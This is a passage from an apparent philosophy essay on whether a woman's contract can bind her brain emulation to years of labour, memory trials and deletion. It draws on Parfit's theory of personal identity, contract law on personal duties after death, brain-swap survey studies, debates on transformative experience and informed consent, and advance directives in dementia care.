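If Ana and her emulation disagree, Ana's decision might prevail because she is the biological original. But if they are equally the same person, it is unclear why having a body should let her decide for both. And if either could consent for both, the emulation could book an operation on Ana's face and the surgeon could go ahead while she protested, which hardly anyone would accept.

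The company might instead follow the wishes of whichever of them, the scanned person or the emulation, will undergo the procedure. This is sensible, but it is the rule we would use for two people, and it lets the emulation refuse. Finally, the two might be one person who has said both yes and no. A surgeon who heard both answers from a patient at the same time would not operate, so the trials would also stop.

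Rothblatt's description of shared pain also seems wrong once the emulation is running separately from Ana. If a trial hurts the emulation, Ana won't feel it unless someone has linked their minds. By contrast, when Rothblatt read about atrocities, the person who chose to read was the one who cried. Chalmers points out that the biological and digital versions may soon be distinct conscious beings in quite different mental states.

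Her claim is more plausible if the scan destroys Ana, since no second will then exists to conflict with the emulation's. But the emulation is refusing, and if it is Ana, its refusal withdraws her consent. A patient who has authorised twenty-two operations can stop after the third. Rothblatt's argument may justify waking the emulation, but it doesn't permit the company to continue against the emulation's wishes.

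The claim that the emulation is Ana could still help the company with the labour clause. But if the emulation is Ana, it owns her house and savings as well as owing her debts. The company cannot consistently treat the emulation as Ana when collecting her debts and as a new person when dividing up her property.

### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that identity is not what matters in survival. In the central case, as Chalmers summarises it, the two halves of someone's brain go into different bodies, and each continues to function well, with much of the original person's mind. The person cannot be identical to both. But if keeping either half alone would have been as good as surviving, keeping both can hardly be as bad as dying. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation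 R. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one earlier person and several later ones.

If Parfit is right, Ana has relation R to her emulation in all three variants, and it no longer matters whether someone started a copy in Singapore. Olson doubts that uploading preserves what matters. He says that if kidnappers copied him into a computer and let him choose which of the two to torture, he would much rather they tortured the computer person, even if he were completely selfish. He admits that his reaction might be mistaken.

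Relation R may give Ana a reason, before the scan, to care about what happens to the emulation, but it does not follow that she has authority over it. Parents have strong reasons to care about their adult children but cannot sign contracts for them. Even if authority does follow relation R, only an earlier self has it over later ones. The woman who goes home after the scan is, like the emulation, a later self of the woman who signed, so her insisting now that the company go ahead adds nothing to the original signature.

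Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, asks whether an earlier promise binds a much-changed later self. He distinguishes connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an event or carrying out an intention, from continuity, meaning an overlapping chain of such links. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less importance, and sometimes none. If so, it becomes more plausible that a promise loses its force as the person who made it changes. He adds that his view of identity supports this conclusion but does not entail it.

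Parfit's argument gives the emulation little help when it first wakes. If the scan worked, the emulation remembers almost everything Ana remembered and has the same character and plans, so it is about as closely connected to the signer as she would have been the next morning. Decades in storage would not change this, because nobody lived through them. The emulation would have a better case late in its term, since it might have changed a good deal by its ninth subjective year. Still, people change over a 25-year mortgage, and most of us think they should keep paying. Under Parfit's argument, the emulation would be free of the agreement only if the change were drastic.

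Someone might try to prevent this by promising on behalf of all their later selves. Parfit thinks it plausible to reply, "I can only bind my present self." He sees no similar difficulty in promising to help another person and all their later selves, because we can also promise one person that we will help someone else.

Parfit's best-known example is about the person who receives a promise. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he loses his ideals and asks for it. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her husband cannot release her from it.

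Parfit's example suggests that an earlier self can keep a claim on others, but not that others gain a stronger claim on the later self. The wife is keeping a promise that she made herself, whereas in the labour clause Ana made the promise and the company wants to enforce it. The company's position therefore differs from the wife's, though it might claim to be loyal, as she is, to the earlier self, in this case the Ana who signed.

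Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that even if Parfit has shown there is no deep sense in which I am the person who will later occupy my body, I have practical reasons to regard us as the same rational agent. Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies like this fail. Even if Korsgaard's succeeds, it is hard to extend to Ana's emulation, which does not occupy her body. If Ana survives the scan, she and the emulation have separate bodies and can carry out opposing plans. If the scan destroyed her, the emulation might well choose to think of itself as the same agent, since nobody else is left to finish what she started. That would give it a reason to take up her commitments, but it could still decide that her commitment to ten years of labour was not worth keeping.

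Parfit also suggests that later selves could inherit commitments from earlier ones, if it makes sense to think that we inherit some of our parents' commitments. The company could then concede that the emulation is not the woman who signed but still argue that it inherited her promise.

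## Whether promises can pass to someone new

If the emulation is a new person, the company has to explain how Ana's promise passed to that person. Parfit's comparison with inheriting a parent's commitments suggests one way, but he gives it little support. He says most of us think our commitments do not bind our children, and that people who accept his view of identity may come to think the same about their later selves. Anyone who argues that the emulation owes what Ana promised therefore has to show why it differs from a child in this respect.

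### Whether people think obligations follow the mind or the body

*Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with nearly 5,000 participants, on what someone owes after science-fiction brain surgery. None of the scenarios involved uploading, but most separated a person's mind from their body.

The first study asked 289 Americans about someone who takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket and then suffers a head injury. Surgeons replace the damaged brain tissue. In one version the patient wakes up unable to swim, and in the other the patient wakes up without a moral conscience. Participants saw a much bigger change of identity in the second version, but this had no detectable effect on what they thought the patient owed. Across both versions, 87% said the patient still had to repay the loan and 92% said the patient still had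 to pay the ticket. These answers don't necessarily show that people let debts pass to new persons, as the company might conclude, because calling someone "a different person" often means only that their character has changed, and nobody else in the story could have owed the money.

The later studies added a second person who might owe the debt. In one, Jane owes $2,000 and crashes her car into Anne's, and doctors put each woman's brain in the other's head. Participants decided how much the bank should take from the account Jane had before the operation and how much from Anne's. Of the 257 who thought someone should pay, 50% took everything from Jane's old account, which Protzko and colleagues counted as the obligation following the body. Another 21% took everything from Anne's, which they counted as the obligation following the mind, and the rest divided the payment.

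The 50% figure is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks Jane now lives in Anne's body may well think Jane still owns her old account. They would therefore charge that account, and the researchers would count them as believing that obligations follow the body.

A larger study, with 1,500 people chosen to resemble the American adult population, included a question without this problem. In it, a court sentences John to 20 months in prison, and he then swaps brains with Adam. Among participants who understood that John's memories go with his brain, 41% wanted the person with John's brain to serve the whole sentence, and only 11% wanted the person with John's body to. For a fine, the figures were 35% and 26%. The university's announcement of the research, *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023), reports that people divided roughly into thirds between following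 the mind, following the body and splitting the obligation. That summary leaves out how much the answers depended on the obligation. Prison is the closest of these burdens to ten years of labour, because somebody has to live through it, and it was the one people were least inclined to assign to the body.

In the last study, John had signed a contract before the swap to work 40 hours a week for a new company, and participants decided how many hours each patient now owed. The 679 laypeople and the 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers fell into the same three camps, but the professionals were more likely to assign the work to the patient with John's body and Adam's brain. That would be bad for an employer who had hired John for his skills. Protzko and colleagues suggest that professionals may favour the body because it is easy to identify, which makes obligations easier to enforce.

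People who assign obligations by body would leave Ana's with her if she survived, but a destructive scan would leave no living body to assign them to. People who assign obligations by mind would probably hold the emulation to the contract after a destructive scan. If Ana survived, though, both she and the emulation would have the mind that signed, which never happens in a brain swap. The results give little support to the idea that a promise can pass to someone new. Participants tended to assign the work contract to whichever patient they thought was John (a correlation of 0.44), so many were probably deciding who John was and then holding him to the contract.

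### What happens to a promise when someone dies

A basic rule of contract law is that two people cannot impose duties on a third by agreement between themselves. Ana and the company could not, for example, contract for her neighbour's labour. If the emulation is a new person, it is a third party too, even though it remembers the negotiations.

Some of Ana's obligations could outlast her, but they would fall on her estate. According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2022), the personal representative who winds up a dead person's affairs must pay their debts and generally perform their contracts. In *Stormer Estate*, a Pennsylvania court gave the same general rule but said the representative is liable for contracts only up to the value of the assets received.

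Duties that the dead person had to perform personally end at death. The Queensland Law Handbook gives writing a book and conducting a concert as examples. The rule was already old when English judges relied on it in *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), a case about a music hall that burned down before a series of concerts. They noted that people who promise to work for a set period rarely mention death, but their executors are not liable if they die, because both sides assumed the worker would be alive. By the same reasoning, the judges excused both parties to the concert contract. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts §262* (1981) covers such cases under the heading "Death or Incapacity of Person Necessary for Performance".

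A personal contract can end when one party can no longer perform, even if a capable substitute is available. In *Farnon v. Cole*, a conductor had a contract to work with the singer Nat King Cole. The conductor had once led a show in which Frank Sinatra replaced Cole, who was in hospital. The court still held that the contract depended on Cole's continued existence and personal activity.

If a destructive scan counts as death, it ends Ana's duty to work. The $2 million debt may survive if the agreement makes it a separate debt rather than a deduction from future wages. If she leaves a house and savings worth $700,000, the company could collect that amount but would lose the other $1.3 million, and it would have no claim on the emulation. A delayed scan would very likely have the same result under present law, because preservation has to wait for legal death.

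The company can reasonably reply that Ana's death excuses nothing. Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, notes that a death does not excuse performance if it was objectively foreseeable when the parties made the contract. Courts cannot apply this rule too literally, since everyone can foresee dying and personal duties would then never end at death. But Ana's death was part of the plan, and neither side expected the biological Ana to do the work.

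That argument, however, supports a claim against Ana's estate, not against the emulation. If Ana promised that someone else would work, she gave a guarantee. *Taylor v. Caldwell* describes similar apprentices' contracts of the time, in which the apprentice promised to serve for seven years and the father separately promised that the apprentice would do so. If the apprentice ran away, the master could enforce the father's promise. In the same way, the company could seek damages from Ana's estate, or from Ana if she survived. Unlike the apprentice, the emulation has made no promise of its own that the company could enforce.

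An emulation could make a promise by its conduct. In *Recognition Of Personal Contract After Death Of Party*, Page says that heirs who treat a dead person's personal contract as still in force become bound by it. An emulation that woke, worked for a month and drew wages under Ana's agreement might therefore have taken over the agreement, perhaps without realising that it had a choice. The emulation in the example, however, has refused from the start.

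### The "different selves" argument in contract law

Some American courts have come close to treating one living person as two parties. They reason that a person may have changed so much since making an agreement that enforcing it would let an earlier self improperly bind a later one. Matsumura calls this the different selves rationale. If it is right about someone who has stayed in the same body, the emulation has a promising defence even if it is the same person as Ana.

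The main cases concern frozen embryos. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (Massachusetts, 2000), a couple had signed clinic forms giving any remaining embryos to the wife if they separated. When they divorced, she wanted to use the last four and he objected. The court found no binding agreement, but added that it would not have enforced even a clear one that made someone a parent against their will. In 2001, New Jersey's highest court said it would enforce such agreements only if both partners remained free to change their minds until the embryos were used or destroyed.

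The legal scholar Anthony Kronman supplied much of the theory in 1983. As Matsumura summarises it, someone whose goals change radically, for example through a religious conversion, may no longer be able to make sense of an earlier decision. A court that forced them to carry it out would impose a kind of self-enslavement. Kronman was mainly concerned with orders to perform personal services, and he accepted that the person might have to pay damages. His theory could therefore free the emulation from ten years of work but leave it with the debt.

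Matsumura thinks the rationale is mistaken, partly because people can change their minds again after a court rules. Norma McCorvey, the "Roe" of *Roe v. Wade*, sued for the right to an abortion and later campaigned against abortion. Courts have no obvious reason to treat what someone wants during a lawsuit as what they truly want. In the New Jersey case, the court protected the wife's change of mind by allowing the embryos to be destroyed, which would prevent either partner from changing their mind again.

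Matsumura also doubts that changes of goals usually divide a person into separate selves. Most people fit even large changes into one life story. A former believer will normally say "I used to be religious" rather than talk about the believer as somebody else. Matsumura draws on a narrative theory of identity, which holds that past actions become a person's own partly because the person includes them in this story.

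How far this counts against the emulation depends on why it refuses. If it says "I signed this, and I was a fool", it includes the signature in its own story, and Matsumura's argument gives some reason to hold it to the contract. If it says "Ana signed this, and I am not Ana", it leaves the signature out of its story. But nobody should be able to escape a mortgage by telling their life story differently. Whose past it is must therefore depend on some fact independent of the story, and the narrative theory does not settle whether Ana's past belongs to the emulation.

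Parfit's argument about later selves and the different selves rationale both apply poorly to an emulation that has just woken up, because it has hardly had time to change. But Matsumura's point about later changes of mind does help the emulation with the deletion clause. If the company respects its refusal, the emulation can still accept deletion next year, but it cannot reconsider once deleted.

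### The Nineteenth Century Russian

Parfit's Nineteenth Century Russian raises the same issue outside the courts. The Russian makes his wife promise never to let him take back his gift of land to the peasants, and later asks her to release him. It matters that his judgement is sound when he asks. If a smoker makes you promise never to give them cigarettes, Parfit thinks you may keep refusing when they beg, because addiction clouds their judgement. But most of us believe that people who are thinking clearly can always release others from promises made to them. So if the wife agrees that her husband is thinking clearly, she can refuse him only if she believes he is no longer, in the relevant sense, the man she made her promise to.

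Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit applies only half of his theory. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self from the young man, he cannot release his wife from a promise she made to the young man. But then the young man had no right to sign away the landowner's inheritance, because Parfit also thinks people cannot bind their later selves. Beck adds that the wife has aged too, and if twenty years have made her a new self, neither her promise nor her marriage vows still bind her.

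The company faces a version of Beck's first objection if it defends the deletion clause as loyalty to Ana, on the grounds that it promised her it would erase the emulation whatever the emulation later wanted. This defence fails whether or not the emulation is Ana. If it is Ana, then it received the promise and, since its judgement is sound, can release the company. If it is someone else, Ana was arranging another person's death. Beck allows that there could be a concept of promising that lets one person bind another, but it would be a new concept, and the company would have to explain why anyone should accept it.

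### Two emulations and one promise

Ana's agreement does not specify how much of the ten years and $2 million each emulation would owe if the company started two. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | One emulation | Two emulations | Ten emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes the whole promise | 10 years and $2 million | 20 years and $4 million in total | 100 years and $20 million in total |
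| They divide the promise equally | 10 years and $2 million | 5 years and $1 million each | 1 year and $200,000 each |
| Copying cancels the promise | 10 years and $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Every emulation is a new party and owes nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the first rule, the company can collect more by running the same file again. A lender cannot collect a loan ten times by photocopying the contract. The company could write an agreement under which every emulation owes ten years, but if the emulations are new people, Ana had no power to agree to that for them.

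Ana made only one promise, so the first rule doesn't follow even if both emulations are Ana and both remember promising ten years. Parfit considers the suggestion that the two people who result from dividing someone are really one person. If that were true of the emulations, one person would owe ten years in total and could work them off in two places at once, with each emulation working five years.

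Equal division is fairer, but it is hard to apply if the emulations wake at different times. Suppose the company starts the second emulation after the first has worked for eight years. If the original ten years are divided equally, the first has worked three years too many. If only the remaining two are divided, the first works nine years and the second works one.

It also leaves open what happens if one emulation refuses. When people borrow money together, the standard legal solution is joint and several liability. The lender can demand the whole debt from either borrower but can collect it only once, and whoever pays can recover a share from the other. This would work reasonably well for the $2 million. But if the same rule applied to the labour, the willing emulation could end up working for ten years because the other refused, and money would be poor compensation for the extra five. Joint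 borrowers also normally choose to borrow together, while neither emulation chose to have a twin.

Equal division could encourage the company to make more copies. With 3,650 emulations, each would owe only about one day of work, but the company would have created 3,650 people whom it could claim a right to erase under the deletion clause when the project ends.

The third rule, which follows from the theories that deny identity after copying, cancels the whole debt as soon as a second emulation wakes. The fourth is the only rule under which starting another copy changes neither what an existing emulation owes nor what the company can collect. The company could fairly object that the fourth rule is consistent only because the company always loses under it. Still, this rule avoids the arbitrary results of the other three, and ordinary contract law implies it if the emulations are new people.

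The answers from participants who split obligations in the brain-swap studies do not help much here. In the study about Jane's debt, Protzko and colleagues scored each answer by the share taken from each account, so someone who charged both women the full $2,000 would have the same score as someone who charged them $1,000 each.

### Children and the workers in *Severance*

Parents are the most familiar example of people who create someone new and then make binding decisions for them. They choose schools and consent to operations, sometimes with lifelong effects. But they hold this power for the child's benefit, and it ends when the child is able to decide. A couple who borrow money for fertility treatment cannot put the loan in the child's name, even though the child would not exist without it. Children can also later cancel many of the contracts they make for themselves.

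If Ana had a parent's authority, she could set aside money for the emulation's running costs, or leave instructions for treating it if it woke in pain and confusion. It is much harder to see how she could commit it to ten years of work for the company, let alone to deletion. The company might argue that the labour clause was in the emulation's interests, because nobody would have paid for the scan without it, and a life with ten years of work in it is better than no life. But by the same argument, parents who would have a child only if it worked on their farm until it was thirty would gain a right to its labour, and parents have no such right.

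Unlike a young child, the emulation can make its own decisions from the moment it wakes, so authority like a parent's would expire before the company could rely on it. But the emulation also remembers considering the terms and choosing to accept them, as a child would not, and this helps the company.

The television series *Severance* depicts someone with no such memory. Its office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from all their others. The "outie", who lives outside the office, signs the employment contract and spends the salary. The "innie" is conscious only at work and remembers nothing of the outside, including the decision to take the job. One innie, Helly, repeatedly tries to resign. Her outie refuses and sends her a recorded message saying that Helly is not a person and does not make the decisions.

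An innie has the signer's body but no memory of signing, which is the reverse of the emulation's situation. On a biological view of identity, then, Helly is the person who signed and the emulation is not. Yet even if Helly and her outie are one human being, ignoring Helly's refusal seems wrong, because her outie makes the decisions while Helly does all the work. The same objection applies to letting Ana go home after a non-destructive scan and insist that the company put her emulation to work.

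The argument from Helly's case is less persuasive after a destructive scan. Helly's outie gets a salary without experiencing the job. If Ana expected to wake up as the emulation, she believed she would have to do the ten years of work herself. So she had a strong reason to take the terms seriously, and she did not sell someone else's labour to make her own life easier.

The remaining difference is that the emulation remembers agreeing. Suppose surgeons gave you an accurate copy of your neighbour's memory of borrowing $5,000. You would remember signing and intending to repay, and you might feel guilty when the bank called, but you would not owe the money. Similarly, the emulation's memory prevents it from claiming ignorance of the terms, and it may well feel that it should honour them, but if it is not Ana, remembering her promise does not make the promise its own. The company could object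 that the emulation received Ana's whole mind and not just one memory. That is a reason to think the emulation is Ana, but not a reason to think her promise passed to someone else.

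## Whether anyone can give informed consent to becoming an emulation

Even if the emulation is Ana, the company needs its second premise, that her agreement was valid when she gave it. Suppose nobody deceived or pressured her and she read every page. She had still never been an emulation, and if she was among the first volunteers, she could not have asked anyone who had. Some philosophers argue that this kind of ignorance prevents informed consent.

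### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes what they care about. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches people how it tastes but rarely changes their priorities. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that having a first child usually meets both conditions.

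She borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Before that, she could not have known whether she would find it joyful or frightening, or how strongly she would feel.

This is a problem for anyone who decides by imagining how things would turn out. In standard decision theory, you estimate how good each possible outcome would be, weight that value by the outcome's probability, and choose the act with the highest total. A prospective parent who cannot know what having a child would be like cannot estimate those values. More cautious rules do not help, because someone who picks the option with the least bad worst outcome still has to know how bad the worst outcomes are. Paul concludes that people who choose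 on the basis of what parenthood would be like are not choosing rationally, whether or not they have the child.

Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before the scan, Ana cannot know what it is like to live as an emulation.
2. Living as one may change what she values, in ways she cannot foresee.
3. So she cannot judge how good or bad the company's terms would be for her.
4. Informed consent requires the ability to use information to weigh the options.
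5. Therefore, Ana did not give informed consent to the terms.

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, make a similar argument about patients. Under British guidance, a patient with capacity must be able to use the relevant information to reach a decision. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon doubt that patients can do this when the treatment may transform them. If clinicians treat such a decision as ordinary, they should be able to say how much information is enough, but no amount would be. If they treat it as transformative, they have no basis for deciding what to tell the patient.

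One of their cases, based on real patients, is a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons explained in depth how the operation would affect eating, drinking and speaking, and the patient was satisfied with the explanation. Six months later the patient was disappointed and resentful, but did not dispute having been told what to expect. Ana's emulation could easily say that it, too, remembers the terms but did not know what living under them would be like.

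But the patient's regret does not show that their consent was invalid. Without the operation, the patient would probably have died after a painful illness, and few people would say the surgeons wronged the patient by operating.

### Whether Ana needs to know what it is like

Being an emulation might be less strange than seeing colour for the first time. If the company gave Ana a good virtual body and a pleasant virtual room, her first morning might feel fairly ordinary. Sharadin's *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) argues that people can work out what an experience will be like from facts about it and about themselves. Parents lose sleep and money, for example, and most adults already know how both feel. Ana could similarly reason from long hospital stays, remote work, or months away from home. These comparisons help least with experiences that have no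 human counterpart, such as learning that someone paused her for a year or that another copy of her is next door.

Ana may also be able to judge an outcome without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box imagined by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) in *Expecting the Unexpected*. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but cannot describe it, so it would be sensible to look. Surgeons already have somewhat similar evidence. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon cite a study in which 77% of people who had their noses reshaped rated the operation as worth it, compared with 93% for tummy tucks. Someone can use those figures without knowing how it feels to have a different nose.

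Paul replies that people who rely on others' ratings are no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like for them. She thinks that to choose authentically about their own lives, people must assign the values themselves. That may be right about choosing well, but it does little to show that consent is invalid. People can validly consent to things for poor reasons, or because a friend recommended them. Paul's argument is about whether a way of deciding is rational, while the objection to Ana's consent depends on the much stronger claim that nobody can authorise what they cannot imagine.

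Medicine does not accept that stronger claim. Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, points out that the law requires doctors to disclose material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, and patients to choose voluntarily. It does not require patients to foresee who they will become. If it did, hardly anyone could consent to donating an organ or having high-risk surgery. An adult who has always been deaf cannot know beforehand what hearing is like, but can still agree to a cochlear implant after learning about the operation and its likely results.

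So consent seems to require knowing facts about outcomes rather than having experienced them. This is a good reply for later signers, but early volunteers would not have the facts either. The first person to sign Ana's agreement could not learn how many emulations find the work unbearable, because no emulations would exist yet. People consent to first-in-human drug trials with roughly as little information, but they do not agree to stay in them for ten years.

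Later, the company could give signers the results of tests on earlier emulations. Linssen and Koene want functional tests of how faithfully an emulation reproduces a brain, partly to help people make personal decisions. Reports from emulations would also help if those emulations had been used in similar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a warning by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose that half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one cannot simply rely on the 50% figure. Similarly, Ana could learn little about memory trials from the glowing reports of emulations that write novels. She would also need to know whether the company had erased the emulations that complained.

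If the scan were non-destructive, the company could run an emulation of Ana for a month and let the two of them talk before she signed. This would give Ana unusually good evidence, because she would learn whether someone with her character and history would take the deal again, which no surgical patient can find out. She may well still not know what being an emulation is like. Paul remarks in a footnote that even a perfect duplicate of you who had a child and told you about it probably could not convey what it was like. But the trial emulation would itself have woken without such evidence, and somebody would then have to decide what happened to it.

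The possibility that Ana's values will change is harder to deal with. Richard Pettigrew, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises him, thinks people can gather evidence about how preferences change and include it in their decisions. Suppose the company tells Ana that 60% of emulations that agreed to deletion no longer accept it after a year. Her consent is then better informed, and so more likely to be valid. But the company also knows from this figure that most people who sign will come to reject what they signed, which weakens the case for relying on their consent later.

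### Consent to psychedelic therapy

The closest real case is psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with a therapist's support. Clinicians have to write consent forms for an experience that may be unlike any the patient has had and may alter their personality or values. Kious, Peterson and McGuire, in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, note that some have suggested valid consent might therefore be impossible. They point out that this would hinder research, since most studies cannot go ahead without consent.

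A patient with severe depression may still know what matters most for the decision, because they want to stop living as they do now and can learn how often the treatment helps. That is a good reason to think patients can consent, but it applies to Ana only if her present life is bad enough. She resembles the cancer patient if she is dying and the scan is her only chance of any future, but not if she is healthy and curious, because then she is giving up a familiar life for an unknown one.

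In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) says informed consent has two functions, which are to protect patients from anything they have not authorised and to help them make decisions that fit their values. Jacobs thinks better consent procedures may be enough for the first function but cannot achieve the second when the treatment is transformative. This seems more convincing than saying that consent to psychedelics is simply possible or impossible. Patients can know that they are letting a therapist give them a powerful drug, even if they cannot tell whether they will endorse the person they become.

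Some of the proposed procedures would suit a scanning clinic. Psychiatric News (2024) reports recommendations that include disclosing practitioners' conflicts of interest, quizzing patients on their understanding, and using virtual reality to simulate the experience. Ana could spend a week in a headset, doing the company's work in the room where her emulation would live. She would learn whether the work bored her, though she could still take the headset off. In an accompanying editorial, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum agreed with the recommendations but said patients also need to know how likely the treatment is to work, how long the benefits last, and how many sessions are best. Ana would need the equivalent information, including how often scans fail and whether emulations deteriorate after several subjective years.

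The comparison also has limits that count against the company. A psychedelic session lasts hours, and the patient then goes home and can decline the next one. Lasting change may depend on what patients do with the experience once they are sober, in their ordinary surroundings and among people they trust. An emulation has no sober state to return to, and the company controls everything it sees and hears. Psychedelic clinics also don't ask patients to commit beforehand to what they will do afterwards. If a clinic made first-time patients promise it half their income for ten years, whatever they came to value after the drug, most people would think the clinic was exploiting their ignorance. They could still accept that the patients had validly consented to the drug.

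### Consent to the scan and consent to the terms

Ana's agreement similarly combines consent to a procedure with consent to what happens afterwards. The scan is a single event, and she can decide about it using ordinary kinds of information. The company can tell her that the scan will destroy her brain, how often scans fail, and what alternatives she has. It also has to tell her that philosophers disagree about whether she would survive, because few risks are more material to a patient than death. If its staff assure her that she will wake up in the data centre, they are presenting a disputed claim as a fact. With honest disclosure, though, there seems to be no special obstacle to valid consent to the scan.

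Ana needs more than this to give informed consent to the terms, because they govern a life she has not yet started. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses the durian, a fruit that people reportedly either love or despise. Paul quotes someone comparing its smell to dead rats. That description may be enough for someone deciding whether to try a bite, but not for someone deciding whether to eat durian every day for ten years with no right to stop.

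This weakens some clauses more than others. Ana can learn a good deal about the work, including the tasks, hours and wages, which is probably enough for a valid contract. The memory trials are much harder to assess in advance because they could alter the memories and preferences she would use to judge them. To consent to deletion, she needs some idea of how much she will want to go on living as an emulation, though she doesn't need to know what being deleted is like, since it may not be like anything. Someone who expects to be bored and lonely might readily agree to deletion, then find friends and work she loves.

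The company could object that the emulation's refusal is uninformed too. On its first morning, it knows what one morning as an emulation is like, but not what ten years would be like. Sakr makes a similar point about abortion, that if unpredictability undermines the choice to end a pregnancy, it also undermines the choice to continue one. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a patient with severe burns who consented to early procedures, later refused even dressing changes, and regretted the refusals before dying of infection.

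So the emulation may well be making a mistake, but a refusal does not have to meet the same standard as consent. A patient with capacity who turns down an operation does not have to prove that they know what recovery would be like, because the surgeon is the one who needs permission. The objection is stronger for the labour clause, because that clause depends on a promise.

### Treating the terms as someone else's burden

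Non-destructive scans create another problem for informed consent. A person who expects to walk out of the clinic may accept harsh terms for the emulation because she thinks somebody else will live under them.

Suppose the company also offers a fee of $100,000, payable to the woman who goes home. Ana thinks each subjective year of work would be as bad for whoever does it as losing $50,000, after allowing for whatever is good about the emulation's life. Let *p* be her credence, or degree of confidence, that she will be the one who wakes as the emulation. If she cares only about herself, her expected gain from a term of *T* years is

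(1 − *p*) × $100,000 − *p* × $50,000 × *T*.

She comes out ahead, or at least breaks even, as long as *T* is no more than 2(1 − *p*)/*p* years.

| Ana's credence that she will wake as the emulation | Longest term she would accept |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 12 weeks |
| 50% | 2 years |
| 1 in 6 | 10 years |
| 10% | 18 years |
| 1% | 198 years |
| 0% | No limit |

So a selfish Ana would sign for ten years only if she thought there was at most a one-in-six chance of having to do the work. Her estimate of that chance depends on her view of personal identity. If she accepts a biological view, or thinks that the closest continuer is always the woman with her old body, it will be close to zero. If she thinks she is equally likely to find herself in either position, it will be 50%. The emulation goes through the same thing whatever Ana believed. Once it wakes, it knows that it is doing the work and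 that the fee went to someone else, so on the same figures it would not agree to a single year.

Real signers are not this selfish, and many would care about someone who shared all their memories. But people often give their own distant future too little weight even when they are sure they will live it, and they do so more easily when they doubt that they will be the one doing the work. This can also happen when the scan is destructive. If Ana is dying, thinks the emulation will be someone else, and wants the fee for her children, she has much the same reason to accept a long term of work.

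Ana's signature would be much better evidence that the terms are tolerable if the company paid the $100,000 to the emulation, who bears the burden. Her expected gain would then be *p* × ($100,000 − $50,000 × *T*), so she would refuse any term longer than two years, whether her credence that she would be the emulation was 90% or 1%. Only a signer who was certain that she would not be the emulation would have no selfish reason to object to a longer term.

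Ana's expectation of going home also affects whether she consented at all. Suppose a woman signs a form allowing surgeons to operate on the patient in bed 4, without realising that she is that patient. She has hardly consented to her own operation. If Ana signed believing that somebody else would undergo the memory trials, she did not knowingly accept them for herself, even if the correct theory of identity implies that the emulation is Ana. The objection is weaker against the labour clause, because that clause is part of a contract. But if the company advertised the scan by telling people they would go home the same afternoon, it encouraged the mistake.

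The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that researchers could successfully run, taken from Miguel Acevedo. Most uploads in the story wake disoriented and soon panic, but copies of Acevedo wake cheerful and eager to help because he was scanned before people widely understood the dangers of uploading. The most cooperative copies therefore come from someone who knew very little about what he was agreeing to. A company that judged its consent procedure by how calm its emulations were on waking could reward staff for explaining the risks poorly.

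It is less obvious why people who knew the dangers would let anyone scan them. Some may have had no choice, but Ana's calculation suggests that others may each have expected to be the one who went home. That would also help explain the panic, since an upload would discover on waking that it had been wrong.

Acevedo himself survives the scan and later wants every copy deleted. By then he has seen what people do with his copies, so he is much better informed than when he agreed to the scan. But he still does not have to live as a copy, and a copy that wakes up cheerful may not want to be deleted.

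## Advance directives and the dementia debate

The company's third premise is that an agreement like Ana's overrides a present refusal by someone with capacity. The most developed theory of how earlier wishes can govern later treatment comes from the debate over dementia, where a patient's old instructions sometimes conflict with what the patient now seems to want.

### Margo and precedent autonomy

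The standard example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read her mystery novel in no apparent order and could not remember people's names, but a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors would have to decide whether to let a contented woman die because of a document she might not remember.

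According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal approach is for surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, to follow a directive if there is one. If there isn't, they try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and if they can't, they act in the patient's best interests. This order suits the patients for whom lawyers first developed it, who had lost consciousness and so could not acquire new interests as Margo has.

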